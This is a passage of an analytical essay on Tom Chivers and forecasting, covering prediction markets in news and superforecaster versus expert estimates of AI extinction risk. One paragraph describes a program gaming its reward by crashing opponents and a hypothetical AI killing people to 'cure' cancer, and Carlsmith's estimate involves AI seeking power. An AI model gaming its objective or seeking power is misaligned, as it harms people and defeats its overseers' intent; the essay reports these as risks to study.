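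The superforecasters are also a problem for his argument. They are at least as comfortable with probabilities as any blogger, yet their February 2020 forecast was badly wrong, so that comfort can't be enough. More plausibly, the bloggers were quicker to act on a small risk, which they could have done without forecasting the pandemic any better than anyone else.

Chivers changed his own habits. By 2021 he had become unhappy with public health bodies that treated the lack of a randomised trial as proof that something didn't work. He preferred to make a best guess and weigh the downsides against the benefits. This approach is probably the most useful thing he took from the rationalists, because a reporter can apply it to an ordinary story without forecasting anything.

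### Betting odds as news

Prediction markets have got around one of the obstacles Chivers described, because they make probabilities sell. He discussed markets and the media on a forecasting podcast in early 2022, and he now writes Semafor's Flagship newsletter, but he doesn't seem to have published a detailed case for or against quoting market prices, or Metaculus, in news stories. It is therefore unclear whether he supports what broadcasters now do with prediction markets.

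Futrelle (2026), in *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*, reports that monthly trading on prediction markets passed $20 billion in January 2026, up from $1.2 billion near the start of 2025. Semafor's *The High-Stakes Future of Prediction Markets* reports that US markets were handling nearly $2 billion a day by July. The two largest are Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency.

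Most of this money has nothing to do with news. In January 2026 Scott Alexander put sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. An analysis in Asterisk (2026), by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, puts sport's share at Kalshi at roughly 90%. It also examined about 194,000 markets and found 6,797 that might provide useful information. These now trade about $466 million a month, which is around 2% of Futrelle's January total, though the two figures come from different counts. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) argues that there is no evidence that betting on trivia trains good forecasters, as some people hope.

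The Intercept's *These Apps Let You Bet on Deportations and Famine* reported in December 2025 that CNN and CNBC had nevertheless made deals with Kalshi, and Yahoo Finance with Polymarket. Vincent writes in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* that the markets pay for these deals, and regards them as a form of brand placement. That should worry anyone who shares Chivers' concern about incentives, because a broadcaster has a reason not to ask whether its sponsor's numbers are reliable.

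Still, a price can be useful to readers. During the Iranian protests of January 2026, Polymarket gave a 20% chance that Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, would be out of power by the end of the month. Alexander found that the figure helped him judge how serious the protests were, and noticed that articles about them didn't mention it. Asterisk gives an example from June 2025, when many Middle East experts dismissed the idea of an American strike on Iran's nuclear programme. The markets gave it a 58% chance that week, and the strike happened.

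Anyone who quotes a price should also know what it measures. Each bettor counts in proportion to the money they put in, so the price is not a poll. In October 2024, Semafor's *French trader behind bets that shifted US election prediction market, Polymarket says* reported that one man had bet $45 million on Donald Trump, whose odds had risen from 50% to 61% that month. Trump won, but viewers who saw the 61% couldn't know how much of that figure was due to one man's bets.

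Vincent cites a study of 1.72 million accounts which found that 3% of traders account for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. That isn't necessarily a fault, since Tetlock's superforecasters were the top 2% and a market is one way of giving such people more influence. But Tetlock identified his best forecasters by scoring them, whereas a reader can't tell whether a market's best traders are skilled or have inside information.

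The wording of the contract matters too. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the US government announced it would run the country. Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion, because its rules required an attempt to establish control over territory. A newsreader who had presented the price as "the chance that America invades Venezuela" would have misled a lot of people.

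### Bets by insiders

Shortly before Maduro's capture, an account probably about a week old bet about $33,000 on his removal and made about $400,000. Futrelle also cites the New York Times, which found that more than 300 bets of at least $1,000 were placed in the 24 hours before the strikes on Iran that killed Khamenei on 28 February, and that at least 16 accounts made over $100,000 each. Nobody has shown who was behind the Maduro bet, and some of these traders may have been lucky.

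Alexander argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for readers, because it makes prices more accurate. He also thinks the press gives a few lurid cases too much attention, given that Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi closer to five thousand. He is right about accuracy, but if insiders start trading only a day before the event, readers get a better price for just that day, while officials have a financial interest in a war.

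For journalists, the more serious danger is that bets are settled by what they report, so a newsroom that promotes betting on the news gives strangers a reason to pressure its reporters. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit Israel. Polymarket bettors wanted him to say that the debris came from an interception, which would have won them their bets, and one who had staked $900,000 threatened his life. In another case, Polymarket settled a bet using a war map that someone at a respected American institute had altered without approval to show a Russian advance that never happened.

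### Are the prices accurate?

The best long record comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, an academic project that caps each trader's position at $500. Vincent reports that it beat the polls 74% of the time between 1988 and 2004. Kalshi and Polymarket have no such cap and cover far more subjects, so Iowa's record doesn't necessarily show how accurate they are.

The Intercept cites a study of political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. Markets beat chance 93% of the time on PredictIt, an older site with stricter betting limits, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. But a hit rate depends on how hard the questions are, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that Kalshi and Polymarket forecast worse. Anyone can get 100% by forecasting that the sun will rise. A hit rate also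 counts a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast as equally good, so it can't show whether either was calibrated.

Asterisk measured calibration and Brier scores at fixed times before each market closed. Among markets lasting 90 days or more, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter ones, about three-quarters of the sample, there was no significant relationship. The potentially useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 and have not improved since. Too few questions overlapped to compare them with Metaculus, so the companies have not shown that betting real money produces better forecasts than a free website. (The analyst now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, and so has a competing product.)

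Before the Wisconsin primary of August 2026, the markets gave the candidate who lost about a 96% chance of winning. That forecast scores 0.92, close to the worst possible. But 96% favourites should lose one time in 25. If 100 of the roughly 6,000 markets that settle each month had a 96% favourite, we would expect about four such upsets a month even with perfectly calibrated prices. If the results were independent, there would be at least one in 98% of months.

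The miss is some evidence that the markets are overconfident. Suppose that, if they are, their 96% favourites really win only 80% of the time. A loss is then five times as likely as it would be with good calibration (20% against 4%). But each win is 1.2 times as likely if the markets are well calibrated, so nine wins are enough to cancel out one loss. Those nine wins don't make headlines the way an upset does.

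To show miscalibration, someone would have to choose a time in advance, such as a week before closing, and count how many favourites lost among all the contracts priced near 96% at that time. Out of 500 independent contracts, about 20 should lose, and anything from 11 to 29 would be unremarkable. Forty losses would be very hard to explain by chance. Contracts on several primaries held the same night are not independent, because a single polling error could affect them all.

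There is some evidence that the markets err the other way. jonbecker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, which summarises 72.1 million Kalshi trades, reports a longshot bias, meaning that outsiders win less often than their prices imply. If so, heavy favourites win slightly more often than theirs imply. But much of Kalshi's trading is in sport, so an overall figure may be weak evidence about elections. Someone would have to count the political contracts separately, and there are far fewer of those.

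## How does he apply forecasting to AI timelines and AI risk?

Chivers treats AI much as he treated Covid, as a disaster that probably won't happen but deserves preparation anyway. Most of the probabilities he quotes are other people's. The best check on them is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, which compared the forecasts of superforecasters and AI experts. The superforecasters' probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about an eighth of the experts'.

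### What he reports and what he believes

Around 2014 Chivers reviewed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of very capable AI, for the Telegraph. Some rationalists emailed him about the review, and a later article on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, led an agent to suggest a book. *The AI Does Not Hate You*, also published as *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, came out in 2019. In surveys at the time, AI researchers' median estimates for when human-level AI would have an even chance of existing fell between 2060 and 2068, about four decades away.

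He explains the worry that a machine will do exactly what it was rewarded for. In one of his examples, researchers bred programs to play noughts and crosses on an enormous board. One program won by playing moves billions of squares away, because its opponents crashed when they tried to hold so large a board in memory. A far more capable system told to rid the world of cancer might, without any malice, kill everyone who could get cancer because that was easier than curing them.

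In an interview published in 2021, Chivers said it was "up for debate" whether AI is a serious problem. He said he found the idea plausible but gave no probability.

In April 2023 he gave several estimates of AI risk, all of them other people's. Leslie (2023), in *A.I. risk for dummies*, asked him what experts thought, in the week that about a thousand of them signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Chivers placed the AI researcher Gary Marcus at the sceptical end, with 1%, but by Chivers' own account Marcus had said that a 1% chance would be worth attention, which isn't the same as estimating 1%. Chivers put AI researchers in general at 5% to 15% for "very bad" outcomes, and admitted that some of them might be counting disasters short of extinction. He put Scott Alexander at 33%, and said the rationalist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought we had already lost.

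Chivers came closest to giving a probability of his own when he said that many people he takes seriously see a realistic chance of things going really badly wrong, "at the sort of rolling double-ones level or higher". The chance of rolling double ones is one in 36, or 2.8%. He was reporting what others think, although he plainly doesn't consider it foolish. But he did agree with Leslie that AI is a bigger existential threat than climate change. He said that, on mainstream forecasts, climate change will leave people worse off than they would have been but still richer than they were in 2000, whereas an AI could hunt down survivors.

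He was just as careful about timelines. He cited a survey in which the average researcher gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything humans can, by 2065. He said that since ChatGPT, researchers had been talking about 20 or 30 years. He warned that experts are notoriously bad at such predictions, recalling that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear power "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilárd worked out how to get it. These statements are more than three years old, a long time in AI, and he may well think differently now.

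### A small chance of a vast harm

Chivers bases his case on the claims that a small probability of a vast harm deserves preparation and that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't negligible.

He has doubted the first claim himself, and in the 2021 interview he wondered whether working on AI safety means falling for "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring it back tomorrow with far more money in it. However little you trust him, he can name a reward large enough to give handing over the wallet a positive expected value. Handing it over is obviously silly, so something must be wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes.

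But Pascal's mugging involves probabilities of perhaps one in a trillion. The median superforecaster in the XPT put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about one in 260. With eight billion people alive, that is about 30 million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. People insure their houses against smaller risks, and nobody considers that a case of Pascal's mugging.

The claim is much less useful for deciding what to do. Chivers told the same interviewer that he donates to malaria and deworming charities because he doubted his money would make any difference to large AI research institutes. This is consistent with the claim, since a risk can deserve far more attention from governments without being the best cause for one journalist to support. The size of a risk also doesn't matter if nothing can reduce it.

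### The debate with Stuart Ritchie

The claim about probability took up more of the argument in September 2023, when Chivers and his co-host devoted a podcast episode to it. In *The AI apocalypse debate*, Ritchie (2023) "plays the role" of a sceptic and questions Chivers, so the objections he raises may not be his own. The episode's sceptical reading includes a post by the journalist Timothy B. Lee on why he isn't worried, and two *Nature* editorials, one arguing that the AI revolution had not yet helped chemistry and the other that talk of doomsday is a distraction.

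Chivers had addressed the complaint about distraction in his conversation with Leslie, saying that biased algorithms are a real problem but that this doesn't make it mad to discuss catastrophe. He is right, but his reply doesn't quite answer the objection, because ministers have limited time, and any they spend on extinction is taken from problems that are already hurting people. Whether that is worthwhile depends, again, on the probability of extinction.

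Listeners argued more strongly for scepticism in the comments on The Studies Show's website. One asked why anyone should trust the timelines of an industry that had promised to make truck drivers obsolete by 2019. Another expected the hosts to be very sceptical of claims made without reliable evidence, for instance about the benefits of breastfeeding, and asked why AI should be different just because the imagined outcome is so bad. A third compared the surveys of AI researchers to a poll of economists in 1798, a tenth of whom might have wrongly shared Malthus's fear that population would outrun food.

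The objection about evidence is a good one, but nobody can run a randomised trial of human extinction, as they could to settle a question about breastfeeding. Waiting for that kind of evidence in practice means deciding to do nothing. The Malthus comparison shows that a survey can't prove the risk is real, but Chivers' argument depends only on there being a chance that the worried researchers are right.

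Who answers the surveys matters more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents to one large survey put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Its own survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to read them. The finding fits both explanations, so it can't show which experts to believe.

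The third listener also made the best sceptical point, which was that if a superintelligent AI would be catastrophic, a slightly less capable one should already be doing serious harm, and in 2023 there was little sign of it. People can at least check this argument as AI improves. Sceptical superforecasters have told researchers that similar evidence of harm would change their minds.

### Superforecasters against AI experts

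The XPT's results came out two months before the podcast debate, but they aren't on the episode's reading list. One listener sent the hosts a link and quoted the main figures. It is unclear whether Chivers has discussed the tournament anywhere. His view would be useful because his two favourite sources of probabilities, superforecasters and AI researchers, disagreed in it.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first forecast alone on 59 questions, then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the teams, so that each side had to argue with the other before forecasting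 again. The tournament had four stages in all, and offered prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasts made in 2022, so for distant questions they used "reciprocal scoring". They asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded those who came closest. This gives participants a reason to think hard, but it measures how well they know each other's opinions. The superforecasters won mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known.

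The table gives the median forecasts about AI. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
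| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Other summaries give different figures for the experts. The podcast's listener quoted a passage from the full report that gives 3.9% for extinction by 2100. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director gives figures of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those match the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause.

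Chivers' dice examples happen to match the two groups' estimates fairly closely. The AI experts' 3% is almost exactly the chance of rolling his double ones. Rolling three sixes in a row, which he gave as an example of something less likely than 1%, has a probability of 0.46%, a little above the superforecasters' figure.

The superforecasters also support part of what he told Leslie about other threats. He thought humanity would survive even the worst nuclear war, and they put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074%, a fifth of their figure for AI. But they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, with a 4% chance for nuclear weapons and about 2% for AI.

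### Why neither side moved

After four months of discussion, with money offered for persuading people, the two groups were about as far apart as when they started. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to reconcile with participants weighing evidence as Bayesians, because two people who share their evidence and trust each other's reasoning should end up closer together. The researchers think it more likely that participants looked for arguments to confirm what they already believed, since a result in 2100 would come too late to embarrass them.

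The experts who took part weren't typical either. According to comments under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists have worried about AI for years. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risks.

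The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. They spent eight weeks reading and arguing, and by the end they could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after GPT-4, so the fall wasn't all due to the sceptics.

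The gap exists because the two groups started from different places, not because of misunderstanding. Disagreement about the next few years of progress explains little of it, since the best short-term question the groups could find would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics took the outside view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group also had a kind of outside view, but based it on the many large animals that died out when humans arrived. Unlike Chivers' wedding guest, who knows to look up the divorce rate, the two sides disagree about which past cases to look up.

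They also differed over long chains of reasoning, which the sceptics distrusted. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made one of the best-known estimates of this kind by breaking the question into parts, as Chivers learned to do at his forecasting workshop. Carlsmith multiplies the chances that dangerously capable AI becomes possible by 2070 (65%), that people have strong reasons to build it (80%), that making it safe is much harder than making it attractive (40%), and that some systems then seek power in very damaging ways (65%):

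0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

Cutting each of those figures by a third lowers the answer from 14% to under 3%. Breaking up the question shows where people disagree, but it doesn't make the answer much more reliable when there is no record to check the parts against.

The two groups agreed surprisingly well over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of AI doing severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045.

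### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute has now scored 38 of the XPT questions that had early deadlines. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, which earned them Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84.

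| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four questions are not independent, because nearly all of them depend on how fast language models improved after 2022. Multiplying the ratios makes the results about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but that overstates the evidence. It is safer to treat the four as one result, which favours the experts by about three or four to one.

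The superforecasters had made this mistake before. From 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict AI scores on tests such as MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and did so again in the second year, while the Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated. Experts did even worse than the forecasters according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), so the ranking is less certain than the direction of the error. These results are awkward for the listener who complained about hype, even if carmakers may have promised too much about driverless trucks.

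The rest of the institute's results don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had been too hopeful about green technology. Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. People's accuracy on these questions also barely correlated with how worried they were about the long run.

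We should expect this if the two kinds of question need different skills. Superforecasters became good by making hundreds of forecasts and finding out within months which were wrong. Nobody has had that kind of practice with forecasts for 2100, and the experts Tetlock studied were already close to chance at five years. Predicting that AI will be good at mathematics is also different from predicting that it will kill people. Someone who follows the research closely could be right about the first without having any special insight into whether governments would respond in time.

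The miss does matter to the superforecasters' risk estimate in one way. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them and the AI experts to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If the superforecasters now accept that AI is coming sooner than they thought, their own answers imply that they should be up to four times as worried. The experts would still be six times as worried as the superforecasters, even with both groups assuming the same date.

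### When will general AI arrive?

The tournament also asked when "advanced AI" would arrive. To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to catch it out, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-style programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports median answers of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts, of whom only nine replied.

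Metaculus users expected general AI much sooner. On 31 October 2022, the day the tournament closed, their median forecast was 2028 for a weaker form and 2040 for a stronger one. The weaker question has an easier Turing test and includes school-level mathematics. The stronger one also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so it could stay open for years after an AI can do any desk job. The XPT's definition falls between the two.

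ChatGPT came out a month later. In April 2023, Chivers told Leslie that researchers were talking about 20 or 30 years, which means 2043 to 2053. Those timelines were longer than Metaculus's forecast from before ChatGPT. He was describing what researchers thought, so this doesn't make him wrong, but he wants forecasts from people with a track record and could have quoted Metaculus, which had done well in Steinhardt's contest. In the institute's comparison, Metaculus's forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 is 1.9%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

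### Are the numbers only guesses?

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post, when millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Chivers had reported similar figures three years earlier. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is "no scientific way to determine the odds", and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation.

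There is good evidence that the numbers are unreliable. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. These can't both be right, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates fell about a million-fold. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for people used to probabilities, which seems likely, but it could still be large. Karger says that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

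King and Kay would presumably take this as a reason to say "I don't know". Whether Chivers' argument holds depends on how wrong the numbers could be. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is ten times too high, the expected toll by 2100 is still about 3 million deaths, which clearly justifies some preparation, but if it is a million times too high, the toll is about 30, which doesn't. So his argument holds if the forecast has an ordinary error, but not if it has the kind of error the public's answers showed. Someone should run the same experiment on superforecasters and AI experts.

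The sceptics in the 2023 study didn't think their low numbers were a reason to relax. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In the XPT, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats. For cheap measures, such as safety research and outside testing, it hardly matters whether the risk is closer to 0.38% or 3%.

Which group is right matters a great deal for expensive policies. A policy that cut the risk by a tenth would save about 3 million lives in expectation on the superforecasters' figure and 24 million on the experts'. Chivers told Leslie that researchers think AI is at least as likely to go wonderfully as terribly, so a long pause would also delay cures and wealth. Whether the pause in the open letter was worth that delay depends on which group is right and on how much a pause would reduce the risk, which the XPT's medians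 don't show.
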